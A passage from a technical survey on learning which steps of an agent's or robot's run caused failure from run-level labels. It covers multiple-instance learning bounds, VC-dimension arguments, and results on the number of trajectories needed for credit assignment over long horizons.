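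| Auer and colleagues | instances | (d²n²/ε²) log(d/δ) bags |
| Blum and Kalai | instances | d²n/ε² bags, ignoring logarithms |
| Auer | instances | (d²n/ε²) log((2d + 2)/δ) bags |

Long and Tan's bound is on computing time and the others are on data, so they aren't directly comparable. But doubling the length of the runs multiplies Long and Tan's bound by more than 4,000, while it only doubles the number of runs required by the last two. None of these formulas is much use for planning an experiment. Auer's constant, which he didn't try to optimise, is about 46,000. For two measurements, 20 steps, an error of 10 percent and δ of 5 percent, his formula requires over a billion runs.

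Auer's algorithm uses every step of every run. It learns what non-faulty steps look like from the successful runs, then subtracts their contribution from the mixture of faulty and non-faulty steps across all runs, which leaves the contribution of the faulty steps.

Suppose 66.8 percent of 20-step runs succeed. If the steps are independent, the share of innocent steps is the twentieth root of 0.668, or 98 percent. Suppose also that the robot moves faster than 2 metres per second in 3 percent of all steps, but in only 1.5 percent of the steps in successful runs. Fast innocent steps make up 0.98 × 1.5 = 1.47 percent of all steps, so the other 1.53 percent must be fast and faulty. The algorithm makes this estimate at many speeds and puts the edge of the rectangle where almost no faulty steps remain beyond it. It does the same for each other measurement.

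Subtraction requires only estimates of how common certain steps are, not the label of any particular step. Kearns had studied learners restricted to such estimates in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* and proved that anything they can learn can also be learned from noisy labels. Blum and Kalai's more efficient method for rectangles uses the same kind of learner.

These bounds grow only in proportion to n, even though the signal shrinks exponentially, because ε in Auer's and Long and Tan's results is the error in predicting *runs*. If successes are rarer than the permitted error, predicting that every run will fail is accurate enough. Auer's algorithm does this in that case by returning a rectangle that covers everything. With q = 0.02 and 200 steps, only 1.8 percent of runs succeed, so a learner that needs 95 percent accuracy on runs can call every step faulty and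 be wrong about 98 percent of the steps.

Doran and Ray (2016), in *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions*, give a bound for accuracy on the instances themselves. The number of examples they require is of the order of

(1/(εγ)) × (V log(1/(εγ)) + log(1/δ)),

where V, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class of rules is. The new quantity γ is the smallest chance, over all innocent steps, that such a step comes from a successful run. For independent steps γ is (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, so this bound does grow exponentially with the length of the run.

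### Steps that depend on each other

An agent chooses each step based on the last, so its steps are not independent. The same objection applies beyond agents. Sabato and Tishby (2011), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, call the independence assumption "very limiting" and think that even approximate independence is implausible for bags that describe a complex object. Doran and Ray note that for molecules, independence would require different molecules to share the same shapes.

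Some of Blum and Kalai's argument survives without independence. The label "innocent" is still always right, because that follows from the standard assumption alone. Picking one step from each run also still gives independent examples, as long as the runs themselves are independent. (Using all the steps of a run is less informative than it was, since neighbouring steps may be nearly the same.)

Innocent steps no longer all have the same chance of a wrong label. An agent that clicks a wrong link may spend the rest of its run trying to recover. The recovery steps may be sensible, but they occur mostly in runs that have already gone wrong. If 95 percent of them are in failed runs, 95 percent get the wrong label, however reliable the agent is on average. A step that opens the task's home page gets a wrong label only about as often as runs fail.

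Subtraction has the same problem, because it assumes that innocent steps look alike in failed and successful runs. Since recovery steps are common in failed runs and rare in successful ones, the algorithm would count most of them as faults. A developer who trusted the result might train the agent not to recover from its mistakes. The estimate of q is also unreliable, because taking the nth root of the success rate makes sense only if the steps are independent.

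Doran and Ray use Simon's result to prove that a learner can still find an accurate rule for instances under unequal noise, provided every negative instance has at least a probability γ > 0 of coming from a negative bag. γ is zero when a negative instance appears only alongside positive ones, as in their example of photographs in which spoons and forks always appear together. The closer γ is to zero, the larger the bound on the data needed. For the recovery steps γ is at most 0.05, so the bound is at least 20 times what it would be with correct labels. If recovery never led to success, γ would be zero and no amount of data would be enough.

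The formula for the noise also fails when steps are not independent, and the error can go in either direction. Consider three cases in which runs have 100 steps, of which two are faulty on average. If the steps are independent, 13 percent of runs succeed and 86 percent of correct steps get the wrong label. If one mistake tends to cause others, so that each failed run contains ten faulty steps, 80 percent of runs succeed and only 18 percent of correct steps get the wrong label. If every run has exactly two faulty steps, no run succeeds and the labels give no information about which steps were faulty.

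Dependence between steps can thus make the labels more informative on average, even while it hides the fact that particular steps, such as recovery attempts, were not at fault. Results that allow arbitrary dependence must also cover the worst cases, where even rectangles are thought to be impossible to learn efficiently. In 2009 Sabato and Tishby wrote that existing theory had shown the problem to be "either trivial or too hard, depending on the assumptions".

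## Dependent steps: predicting failure is easier than finding the fault

Sabato and Tishby reached a result between those extremes by aiming only to predict which runs fail. Their analysis requires runs to be independent of each other but allows any dependence between the steps within a run. The number of runs a learner needs then grows very slowly with run length. The result doesn't cover finding the faulty steps, which requires a further condition on what happens in successful runs.

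### How many patterns a rule can fit

The bound uses the *VC dimension*, the measure of a class's flexibility from the last section. A class of rules *shatters* a set of examples if, for every possible way of labelling them, it contains a rule that produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. A very flexible class can fit almost anything, including chance patterns in the data, so a good fit is weak evidence that a rule is right unless there are many examples. The number of examples that PAC learning requires grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension.

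Rules of the form "a coding step is faulty if it changes more than b lines" have VC dimension 1. Changing b can give any single step either label, but no b makes a 10-line step faulty and a 50-line step not faulty. Suppose large changes go through a review that catches mistakes, so the faulty steps are those that change between a and b lines. These rules have VC dimension 2. They can't shatter three steps, because no range includes the smallest and the largest but leaves out the one in between.

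Every rule for flagging steps also gives a rule for runs, which predicts failure if any step is flagged. The rules for runs can be more flexible than the rules for steps. Suppose each rule flags the steps whose length falls within some range. Run 1 has two steps, of 10 and 40 lines, run 2 has one step of 20 lines, and run 3 has one step of 30 lines. The range from 5 to 25 predicts failure for runs 1 and 2, the range from 25 to 45 predicts failure for runs 1 and 3, and other ranges produce the remaining six patterns. Ranges can therefore shatter three runs, even though they can't shatter three steps.

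Sabato and Tishby's bound limits how far this can go. If the step rules have VC dimension d and no run has more than r steps, the VC dimension of the run rules is at most

max{16, 2d log₂(2er)},

where e is about 2.718. The proof counts labellings. Suppose the class shatters m runs, so that it produces all 2ᵐ patterns of failure. If two step rules predict different outcomes for a run, they must disagree about at least one of its steps. The class therefore labels the steps in at least as many ways as it labels the runs. There are at most rm steps, and by a standard result called Sauer's lemma, a class with VC dimension d can label N items in at most (eN/d)ᵈ ways once N is at least d. It follows that

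2ᵐ ≤ (erm/d)ᵈ.

The left side doubles with each additional run, while the right side grows only as a fixed power of m, so the inequality fails when m is large enough. Solving for m gives the bound.

Rectangles over five measurements have d = 10, which makes the bound about 162 for runs of up to 50 steps and 228 for runs of up to 500. Making the runs ten times longer therefore adds only 66. The formula is somewhat loose, since solving the inequality numerically gives 104 and 142.

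The bound holds for any fixed rule that determines a run's outcome from its step labels, not just the OR rule, as long as the learner knows the rule in advance. It would cover an agent that fails when at least ten of its steps are wasteful, which the standard assumption excludes.

Some growth with log r is unavoidable in general. For any d and r, Sabato and Tishby construct a class with VC dimension at most d whose run rules have dimension at least d⌊log₂ r⌋ (the brackets mean rounding down). For d = 10, this lower bound is 50 for runs of 50 steps and 80 for runs of 500.

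The construction uses binary digits, much like the plan for finding one fault among 100 types in seven runs. For d = 1, there are three runs of eight steps, with the positions in each run numbered from 000 to 111. Each rule picks one position. It flags the step at that position in run 1 if the first digit is 1, in run 2 if the second digit is 1, and in run 3 if the third is. The rule that picks 101 therefore labels runs 1 and 3 as failed. The eight rules give all eight patterns of failed and successful runs, although the class can't shatter even two steps.

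Those classes are artificial, but more familiar ones behave similarly. A *halfspace* flags a step when a weighted sum of its measurements exceeds some limit. For halfspaces in d dimensions, Sabato and Tishby prove a lower bound of ⌊d/3⌋⌊log₂ 2r⌋ on the VC dimension. Diochnos and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order d log r, and show that it holds over any large set of points in general position. For some other rules, the VC dimension doesn't grow with run length. If a step is faulty when it changes more than b lines, only the largest step in a run matters, so the VC dimension stays at 1.

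### A learner for runs, built from a learner for steps

Computing the rule requires an algorithm as well as enough data. Sabato and Tishby show how to turn any step-level learner that tolerates one-sided errors into a learner for runs.

The method first gives every step its run's label. It weights steps from successful runs r times as heavily as steps from failed ones, because every step in a successful run is known to be good, whereas a failed run may have only one faulty step in r. The step learner then looks for a rule that does nearly as well as the best rule that flags nothing in the successful runs. The method turns this into a rule for runs, compares it with predicting that every run fails, and keeps whichever is more accurate.

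The result may be barely better than a coin toss, since the theorem guarantees only 50.25 percent accuracy for runs of 50 steps. But the method can use *boosting*, which repeats the process with different weights on the runs and combines the resulting weak rules into an accurate one by weighted vote. The theorem uses 32(2r − 1)² ln m rounds for m runs, which is about 2.2 million for 1,000 runs of 50 steps. The number of runs in the guarantee also grows a little faster than r², instead of with log r. This growth is polynomial, so the method counts as efficient in theory, even though it needs many rounds and many runs.

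Dropping independence also requires a more tolerant step learner. Blum and Kalai's reduction needed one that tolerates random one-sided noise, while this reduction needs one that tolerates any one-sided errors, including errors that always affect the same kind of step.

The final predictor is a vote among rules that classify whole runs, and it doesn't have to correspond to any single rule that classifies steps. The rules in the vote can flag different steps of the same run and still correctly agree that the run will fail.

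### Right about the run, wrong about the step

Sabato and Tishby warn that run labels are not generally enough to learn accurate rules for steps. In their counterexample, every run contains both a faulty step and a non-faulty one, so every run fails. A learner that always predicts failure is never wrong, but the labels give it no way to distinguish the two kinds of step.

Even when some runs succeed, a learner may not be able to identify the fault. Suppose a warehouse robot sometimes drives too fast near a wall, and brakes hard afterwards every time but never otherwise. The runs where this happens fail, and the rest succeed. "Driving too fast near a wall" and "braking hard" then predict the same outcomes, so a learner that meets Sabato and Tishby's guarantee could return either.

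Doran and Ray prove that a rule's error on runs is at most its error on steps multiplied by the length of the longest run. A rule that mislabels 0.1 percent of steps therefore mispredicts at most 5 percent of 50-step runs. The robot example shows that error on runs gives no such limit on error on steps, because the braking rule predicts every run correctly but is wrong about every faulty step.

### What successful runs have to contain

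Doran and Ray (2014), in *Learning Instance Concepts from Multiple-Instance Data with Bags as Distributions*, give a condition that excludes cases like the robot's. They treat a bag as a probability distribution over instances instead of a fixed list. For a recorded run, this distribution can simply give every step the same probability. The model first draws a run B at random and then draws a step x from it. Write f(x) = 1 if the step is faulty and F(B) = 1 if the run failed. Learning about steps then rests on two requirements:

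- for every faulty step x, P(F(B) = 0 | x) = 0;
- for every innocent step x, P(F(B) = 0 | x) ≥ γ, where γ is greater than zero and the same for all of them.

The probability is the chance that the run succeeded, given that the model drew x from it. The first requirement, that successful runs contain no faulty steps, is part of the standard assumption. The second is the condition on γ from the previous section.

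The last section quoted their theorem's bound on the number of examples needed for an accurate step rule. Each example is one step with its run's label, and each comes from a separately drawn run. For a VC dimension of 10, an error of 1 percent and δ of 5 percent, the bound is about 15 times as large at γ = 0.1 as at γ = 1, and about 194 times as large at γ = 0.01 as at γ = 1.

The probability that an innocent step comes from a successful run must be at least some fixed γ > 0 that is the same for all innocent steps. Suppose an innocent edit of L lines comes from a successful run with probability 1/L. This is positive for every edit, but if edits can be arbitrarily long, it falls below any fixed γ.

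The theorem doesn't require every failed run to contain a faulty step. If a run fails because a server was down, its steps get the wrong label even though none was faulty, but the theorem allows for this if such steps also occur often enough in successful runs. Learning about steps therefore needs only half of the standard assumption, namely that successful runs contain no faulty steps. To predict the outcomes of runs as well, Doran and Ray add the requirement that at least a fixed share π of the steps in every failed run are faulty.

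Masking also seems to no longer be a problem. With a finite list of step types, identifying the faults required that every faulty type sometimes occur without any other fault. Doran and Ray don't need this condition, because they assume that every innocent step type appears in some successful trajectories. If type F never appears in one, it must be faulty, even if the faulty type D is present whenever F is.

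But the labels can't confirm the assumption that harmless steps aren't confined to failures. If F is harmless and occurs only alongside D, the labels are the same as if F were faulty, so the learner wrongly marks it as faulty. An observer needs some other reason to make the assumption.

For an agent, this means that its successful runs must contain every kind of harmless step found in its failed runs. These include the steps it takes after something has gone wrong, such as retrying a command, restoring a file or asking the user for help. The two requirements are in tension here, because successful runs must contain these recovery steps without the mistakes that lead to them.

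Both can hold only if the agent sometimes has to recover from a problem it didn't cause. A developer could arrange this by making a network request fail during a test or putting an obstacle in the robot's path. Successful runs would then include some hard braking, and the labels would rule out braking as the fault.

The condition is also hard to meet on tasks that the agent almost never completes. If the instances are prefixes, it roughly requires that the agent have at least a γ chance of success from every faultless prefix, which is close to a condition used for reasoning chains. An agent that starts a task flawlessly but always fails near the end doesn't meet it.

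### Ranking steps instead of labelling them

When the condition does hold, a developer can look for likely faulty steps by giving every step its run's label and training a standard classifier to estimate the probability that such a step comes from a failed run. The true probability is 1 for a faulty step and at most 1 − γ for any other step. Sorting by an accurate estimate therefore puts the faulty steps first, and the developer doesn't need to know γ. Labelling each step as faulty or not would also require a threshold, which does depend on γ.

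Doran and Ray tested this on simulated data, measuring the ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive instance ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. With enough data, a standard linear classifier reached an AUC of 0.95. But when γ was 0.1 for all negative instances, the same kind of classifier never classified more than 50.2 percent of instances correctly. It presumably classified nearly every instance as positive, since 90 percent of the negative instances carried that label.

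They found a similar contrast on 12 sets of photographs. The simple approach did poorly on accuracy compared with four methods designed for multiple-instance learning, but it ranked as well as the best of them. The condition probably held here, because the photographs showed different objects against the same backgrounds, so background regions appeared in both positive and negative bags.

A ranking may be enough for a developer who plans to inspect the few steps most likely to be faulty. The theoretical guarantee is weak, though, because the number of examples it requires grows with 1/(εγp)⁴, where p is the smaller of the shares of faulty and non-faulty steps. If 2 percent of steps are faulty, p alone contributes a factor of over six million.

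### When computation is the obstacle

Even when the labels determine the answer, computing it may be infeasible. Auer and colleagues showed that an efficient algorithm for learning rectangles from bags would also solve a problem believed to be intractable.

That problem is learning *DNF formulas*, which are rules such as "(late and fragile) or (heavy and not insured)". Each part in brackets is a clause, and the formula is true if at least one clause is true. Each case, such as a particular parcel, becomes a bag with one instance per clause. An instance is positive if the case satisfies that clause, so the bag is positive exactly when the formula is true.

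A single rectangle can represent all the clauses if each instance has one block of measurements per clause. The instance for clause 2 has the parcel's properties, written as 0 or 1, in the second block and ½ everywhere else. The rectangle's limits in the second block match the requirements of clause 2. The range is ½ to 1 for "heavy", 0 to ½ for "not insured", and 0 to 1 for a property the clause doesn't mention. Since ½ is inside all three ranges, the limits in the other blocks never exclude the instance.

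So an algorithm that learned rectangles from bags, in time polynomial in both the bag size and the number of measurements, could learn DNF formulas. If it has to return a rectangle, such an algorithm can exist only if RP = NP, meaning that every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm, which few computer scientists believe. If it may return some other kind of rule, it would settle a question about learning DNF formulas that was still open when Sabato and Tishby wrote in 2012. Their own learner doesn't contradict this result, because nobody had a suitable step learner for rectangles that stayed efficient as the number of measurements grew.

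Doran and Ray point out that the bags in this proof violate their condition. If a parcel satisfies clause 1 but not clause 2, its instance for clause 2 is negative but appears only in that parcel's bag, which is positive. They conjecture that the hardness of multiple-instance learning comes from cases like this.

Even so, their theorem limits only the amount of data needed. The strategy behind it is to choose the rule that contradicts the fewest "faulty" labels without contradicting any "innocent" one, which is NP-hard for some classes of rules. Diochnos and colleagues show that just finding a halfspace that fits a given set of labelled bags is NP-complete, so no efficient method works in every case unless P = NP.

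These results leave room for efficient algorithms in easier cases. Goel and Klivans (2017), in *Learning Neural Networks with Two Nonlinear Layers in Polynomial Time*, provide some that need neither independent instances nor a learner that tolerates one-sided errors. They assume that a run fails with probability

u(average of c(x) over its steps),

where c is an unknown function that scores steps, and u is a known function that never decreases and has a limited slope. One option for c is a halfspace with a *margin*, meaning that no step lies within some distance ρ of the boundary between faulty and innocent. Another is a sigmoid, which changes smoothly from 0 to 1.

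Their algorithm, Alphatron, gives each training run a weight, starting from zero. In each round it predicts every run's chance of failure, then raises the run's weight if the prediction was too low and lowers it if the prediction was too high. To predict a new run, it compares the run's steps with those of each training run and averages the similarities. It then multiplies each average by that training run's weight, adds up the results and applies u.

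The standard assumption fits this model if u is steep enough. Let c be 1 for faulty steps and 0 for the rest. In a run of up to r steps, a single fault makes the average of c at least 1/r, so u(a) = min(1, ra), which has slope r, reproduces the OR exactly. For a fixed margin ρ, the number of runs the algorithm needs is polynomial in the slope, and so in the length of the runs. But the exponent grows as 1/ρ, which makes the guarantee useless if many steps are borderline. Goel and Klivans also guarantee only the predicted chance of failure for each run, not that c is right for any particular step.

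### Assuming more about where steps come from

Another way to compensate for missing step labels is to make assumptions about how the steps arise. *Multi-Instance Causal Representation Learning for Instance Label Prediction and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents CausalMIL, which treats each instance x as generated from a few hidden factors z, so that x = f(z) + noise. Some factors cause the instance's label, while others come from the bag and may only correlate with the label. For example, the way a laboratory stains a tissue slide affects how every cell on it looks but doesn't make any of them cancerous. The steps of an agent's run might similarly share a website or a version of a tool.

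Without further assumptions, many different sets of hidden factors could explain the same data. The paper proves that the factors are identifiable if, besides the standard assumption, the following hold:

- f is the same in every bag, is smooth, and never turns two different sets of factors into the same instance;
- the causal factors determine the label in the same way in every bag;
- within a bag, the factors follow a distribution from the exponential family, a broad group that includes the normal distribution, with sufficient statistics that are twice differentiable;
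- the noise is independent of the factors, and its characteristic function is zero almost nowhere;
- the bags differ enough from each other. If k parameters describe the distribution of the factors, there must be k + 1 bags whose parameters differ in k linearly independent ways.

The last requirement makes use of the grouping into bags, which usually causes the difficulty. The paper compares this to working out an object's shape from its shadows. One shadow isn't enough, but several shadows under different lighting may be, and the bags play the role of the different lighting.

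The factors are again identifiable only up to an equivalence relation, so unlimited data would be enough to recover them but not their order or the scale on which each is measured. The theorem also does not show which factors cause the label.

To separate those, CausalMIL uses the bag labels. In each bag, it picks the instance that its classifier scores highest and trains on that instance alone. The paper argues informally that this favours factors that predict the label in every bag, since factors tied to one bag don't help predict the labels of others. In the robot's case, speed and braking would predict failure equally well in every run, so the method would favour both. Even if it recovered them as separate factors, the developer would still need a successful run with hard braking.

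In experiments, CausalMIL was much better at labelling instances than earlier methods. One test used 100 images of colon tissue, each divided into about 220 patches. Methods were compared by F-score, which combines the share of positive patches found with the share of flagged patches that were positive. CausalMIL scored 0.83, compared with 0.68 for the best earlier method and 0.47 for a method that uses attention weights to pick out instances.

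In another test, each bag contained handwritten digits and was positive if it included a particular digit, such as a 4. CausalMIL averaged 0.97 and the attention method 0.71. The other digits presumably appeared in both positive and negative bags, as Doran and Ray's condition requires, so this test doesn't show how well CausalMIL would do when a harmless instance appears only alongside a positive one.

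## Long trajectories: do labels on whole runs need exponentially many examples?

An agent that works for several hours may take hundreds of steps. According to the theory so far, the number of labelled runs needed to predict failure grows only with the logarithm of their length, but masking makes the signal about any single step shrink exponentially as runs get longer.

Theorists of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, have reached a similar pair of answers. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that labels on whole runs are nearly as good as labels on steps. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) argues that the number of runs needed to judge an early step grows exponentially with the step's distance from the end. The two theorems don't contradict each other, but it isn't obvious which one applies to a collection of failed and successful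 runs.

### When the label is a total

In the model of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, a run has H steps, where H is called the *horizon*. Each step earns a reward that depends on its state-action pair, and the run's label is the total reward. Suppose a run with steps A and B earns 5, one with B and C earns 7, and one with A and C earns 6. Then A must earn 2, B 3 and C 4. If the labels showed only whether a run earned any reward, all three would be the same, and the steps that earn reward could be any two of the three, or all three.

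Real data call for a method that also works when steps rarely repeat. The learner starts with a class ℛ of candidate reward functions and picks the one whose totals fit best by least squares:

r̂ = the r in ℛ that minimises the sum, over all runs τ, of (r(τ) − R)².

Here R is the run's recorded total and r(τ) is the total that r predicts for it. The learner fits r̂ to half of the runs and uses it to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then use that second half.

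The guarantee concerns *policies*, the rules by which an agent chooses its actions. Let J(π) be the average total that policy π really earns and Ĵ(π) the average that r̂ predicts for it. If totals lie between 0 and 1 and ℛ contains the true reward function, then after n runs the gap between J(π) and Ĵ(π) is, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant, at most

H^(3/2) × √(C log(|ℛ|/δ) / n).

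To keep the gap fixed, n has to grow as H³, so doubling the length of the runs requires eight times as many examples. This growth is steep, but much slower than exponential.

The *state-action coverage coefficient* C is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often π visits the pair to how often the recorded runs did. Suppose the recorded agent chose between two actions by tossing a fair coin at each of 50 steps, π always takes the first action, and the state is the step number. Then π takes each of its actions twice as often as the recorded agent did, so C is 2. But π's run of 50 actions is 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times as likely under π as under the recorded agent. Analyses that compare whole runs have to use this much larger ratio.

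Avoiding it is the hard part of the proof, because errors in r̂ can cancel. If r̂ rates one step 0.1 too high and another 0.1 too low, every recorded run that contains both gets the right total, but a new policy might take one without the other. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie bound the resulting error with a *change-of-measure lemma*. Under the new policy, the mean squared error in a run's total is at most about H³C times as large as in the recorded runs.

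The lemma relies on the Markov property, which means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Once a run reaches a given state, nothing before that state affects what comes after, so later errors can't vary with the earlier ones to cancel them. If the error built up before a state that the recorded runs often pass through varied a lot from run to run, the error on whole runs would vary too. Small errors on whole runs therefore mean that the error before this state is nearly the same however the run got there, and the error after it is nearly the same however the run continues.

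States where this fails must be rare in the recorded runs, and the new policy visits them at most C times as often. Most of its runs pass only through the other states, which limit the error from one step to the next.

### The value of a policy and the blame for a step

Even when a run's label is the sum of its steps' values, we can't determine the individual values of steps that always occur together. If every run begins by logging in and ends by logging out, adding 0.1 to the value of logging in and subtracting 0.1 from the value of logging out changes no total under any policy. An estimate of J(π) can therefore be good even when the values for both steps are wrong.

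Even the true rewards may not show where a run went wrong. When a test checks the agent's work only at the end, the last step gets all the reward. If the agent ruins the run by deleting the wrong file at step 3, that step gets a reward of zero, just as a harmless step would.

The *advantage* of an action comes closer to what the developer wants. It is the average result of taking that action minus the average result of the policy's usual behaviour in the same state. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that an agent trained on the advantages of any policy, in place of rewards, still learns the best behaviour. Training on the *Q-function*, the average total reward from an action onwards, can fail because adding up its values counts the same later reward at every step before it arrives. In their counterexample, the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at least a third.

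Estimating advantages usually involves restarting the agent from chosen points, as Shen and colleagues did with coding agents. This provides data beyond the labels on finished runs.

### From a sum to an OR

Counting the faulty steps in a run gives the same label as taking their OR when no run has more than one. With two faults, the count is 2 but the OR is still 1, so correcting only one of them would not change the OR label.

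Counting only the first faulty step would turn the OR into a sum. But a step's reward would then depend on whether an earlier step was faulty, so the state would have to include this, and the observer doesn't know it. Using the whole prefix as the state solves this problem, but prefixes rarely repeat, so covering state-action pairs becomes as hard as covering whole runs. In the coin example, C would rise from 2 to 2⁵⁰. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie point out that this happens with language models when the state is all the text so far.

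*Segment feedback* allows a direct comparison between total-reward labels and yes-or-no labels. An observer divides each run into m equal segments and labels each segment once. The label is either the segment's total reward plus some noise, or a random yes or no. The probability of "yes" is a sigmoid function of the total, so it levels off near 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) analysed problems with a finite list of states, and *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the results to very large state spaces. Both papers measure *regret*, the reward an agent loses while learning.

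With totals, the number of segments makes almost no difference. With yes-or-no labels, regret includes the factor

exp(H × r_max / 2m),

where r_max is the largest reward a step can earn. For runs of 100 steps and r_max = 0.2, the factor is about 22,000 with one label per run, 148 with two, and 2.7 with ten. Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case.

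These yes-or-no labels lose information in a similar way to an OR, although they differ from one in being random. Once a segment's total is high, the label is almost always "yes", and one step more or less barely changes that. A developer who can get only pass-or-fail labels therefore gains a lot from labelling parts of a run separately. Liu and colleagues also let the learner choose where to divide each run, and equal segments gave the best bound.

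### A signal that fades with distance

Emadi motivates the problem with examples from manufacturing as well as AI. A silicon wafer may go through a hundred processing steps before a final test, and the test doesn't show which step caused a defect. In the model, a run passes through a series of abstract states, such as quality grades, and the last state determines the outcome.

Two hypotheses about step t, for instance that it worked properly or that it introduced a defect, imply different probabilities for the state right after the step. Emadi measures this difference by the χ²-divergence, Δ², which for distributions P and Q is the sum of (P − Q)²/Q over all states. Each later step shrinks the difference, because wafers of different grades can end up with the same grade.

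The *contraction rate* η is the largest fraction of the divergence that can survive one step. If there are two states and each step switches between them with probability p, η is (1 − 2p)². A switching probability of 5 percent gives 0.81. With H − t steps still to come, the divergence between the outcomes is at most

η^(H−t) × Δ².

Distinguishing the hypotheses from outcomes alone takes at least about 1/(η^(H−t)Δ²) runs. Turned around, n runs can reach back no further than the *critical horizon*, which is roughly

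ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η) steps.

For 10,000 wafers and Δ² = 0.2, the critical horizon is 47 steps at η = 0.85 and 72 steps at η = 0.90. Emadi concludes that a production line with 50 stages needs at least one intermediate check at η = 0.85 and none at η = 0.90. The theorem doesn't prove the conclusion for 0.90, because it shows that no test can work past the critical horizon but not that one will work within it.

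The required number of runs depends heavily on η:

| Steps before the end | Minimum runs, η = 0.85 | Minimum runs, η = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17,000 | 970 |
| 100 | 57 million | 190,000 |
| 200 | 650 trillion | 7 billion |

The standard assumption fits this model with two states, "no fault so far" and "already faulty". Each step moves a run from the first state to the second with probability q, and the run never returns. The contraction rate is 1 − q, the same rate at which masking weakened the signal for independent steps.

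The OR rule differs in that early steps are no harder to judge than late ones, because a fault in the last step is just as likely to occur alongside other faults as a fault in the first. The formula accounts for this through Δ². Most long runs have already failed by their last steps, so one more fault there changes the state of very few of them and Δ² is small. The formula makes early steps the hardest only if Δ² is the same for every step.

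### Tests and checkpoints

Emadi checked the decay on simulated chains with ten states. The measured divergences matched the formula exactly, but this was guaranteed because the chains were built to reach the bound. Emadi's test of the critical horizon was more informative. With η = 0.7 and 1,000 runs per hypothesis, the formula gives a limit of 26 steps. Accuracy was 89 percent one step from the end and fell to chance at around 23 steps. With η = 0.8, the limit was 41 steps, longer than the 40-step chains, and accuracy stayed above chance throughout.

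These tests don't show how quickly the signal fades in a real agent. The language model experiments, which used school mathematics problems from GSM8K, dealt with other parts of the theory. In one experiment, 8 of 50 solutions reached a wrong answer even though at least 80 percent of their steps were rated correct. Six of the eight had no step marked wrong, because the automatic rating checked calculations and missed mistakes in setting up the problem.

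An intermediate check reduces the number of steps the signal must pass through. Emadi proves that if every step weakens the signal equally, evenly spaced checkpoints are best for the step that is hardest to judge. With m checkpoints in a run of H steps, the longest gap is then H/(m + 1), rounded up. In simulated runs of 20 steps with three checkpoints, even spacing gave a worst-case error of 0.41, compared with 0.69 for random placement and 0.77 for placing them all near the start or all near the end.

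Emadi prices a final test at $10 per wafer and an intermediate check at $50. At η = 0.85, the 50-stage line needs at least 17,000 wafers, or $170,000, without an intermediate check. One check in the middle cuts the minimum to about 290 wafers and the cost to about $17,000. As processes get longer, the number of checks must grow at least in proportion to H/log H to keep growth in the number of runs polynomial.

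When some steps blur the signal more than others, each check is best placed as late as the number of available runs allows. For an agent, this would mean checking more often when its situation changes unpredictably.

Emadi also asks whether restarting the agent many times from one point could replace checkpoints. If the results of the restarts have correlation ρ, W restarts are equivalent to only W/(1 + (W − 1)ρ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. On GSM8K the correlation was about 0.49, and 16 restarts were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones.

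This limit matters less for finding a fault in a particular run. Random restarts from a fixed starting point are independent, so more of them give a better estimate of the chance of success from that point. The correlation matters when someone uses repeated attempts at one task in place of attempts at new tasks.

### Learners that read the steps

Under Emadi's definitions, the learner can see every state in every run, but the lower bound applies only to tests that use the final outcomes. The paper justifies this restriction by arguing that outcomes are the only evidence about whether a step was correct. Outcomes are the only labels, but a learner can also use the recorded steps to work out how the outcome came about.

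In a simple example, an agent is always in one of two states, X or Y. Each step switches its state with probability 5 percent, and the run succeeds if it ends in X. With 50 steps to go, being in X rather than Y raises the chance of success by 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percentage point. An observer with 10,000 runs, half starting in each state, could estimate this difference by comparing the two groups' success rates, but the standard error would be one percentage point. An observer who reads the steps can estimate the chance of switching at each one and combine the 50 estimates. From the same runs, this method estimates the difference at 0.52 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.02.

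So the exponential bound doesn't apply to a learner that reads the steps and can recognise the states. This agrees with the polynomial bound of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, which also relies on visible states and the Markov property. It also agrees with a result that Liu and colleagues cite from Zhuo and others, that exponential dependence on H is unavoidable in the worst case if a learner sees each run's total reward but not its steps.

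Recognising the states may be the difficult part. If they are "on track" and "off track", the learner would need to judge which state a run is in, and the labels don't include that information.

Multiple-instance learning offers another way to avoid the bound, because it assumes that one rule applies to similar steps wherever they occur. If an agent sometimes deletes files near the end of a run, where the signal is still strong, the learner can use the outcomes to work out whether deletion is harmful, then apply the answer to a deletion at step 3. This doesn't help with Emadi's hypotheses, which differ only at one position, or with mistakes that occur only at the start, such as misreading the task.

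Emadi instead attributes the conflict with Jia, Rakhlin and Xie to coverage, which the paper says grows exponentially in long processes where each step may fail. The paper does not prove this, and its truth depends on whether the agent can recover. In one of the paper's own examples, a chain of reasoning is on track, contains a minor error or contains a fatal one, and can move from any of these states to any other with probability at least 0.1. After the first step, recorded runs are therefore in each state at least a tenth of the time, so no policy can visit a state more than ten times as often as they do, however long the run.

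Under the standard assumption, though, coverage does grow exponentially with the number of steps, H. A perfect agent is always in the state "no fault so far", while the recorded agent is still in that state after H steps with probability (1 − q)^H. At q = 0.02 and H = 400, the ratio of these two probabilities is about 3,200, which is also the average number of recorded runs per success.

A learner can't make up for a shortage of successes by analysing the steps better, because every run has the same label until the first success, so the labels give no information about which steps are faulty. With 1,000 steps, only about one run in 590 million would succeed. An agent that averages one fault per run doesn't have this problem, because it succeeds about 37 percent of the time whatever the run length.

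### An exponential cost in two steps

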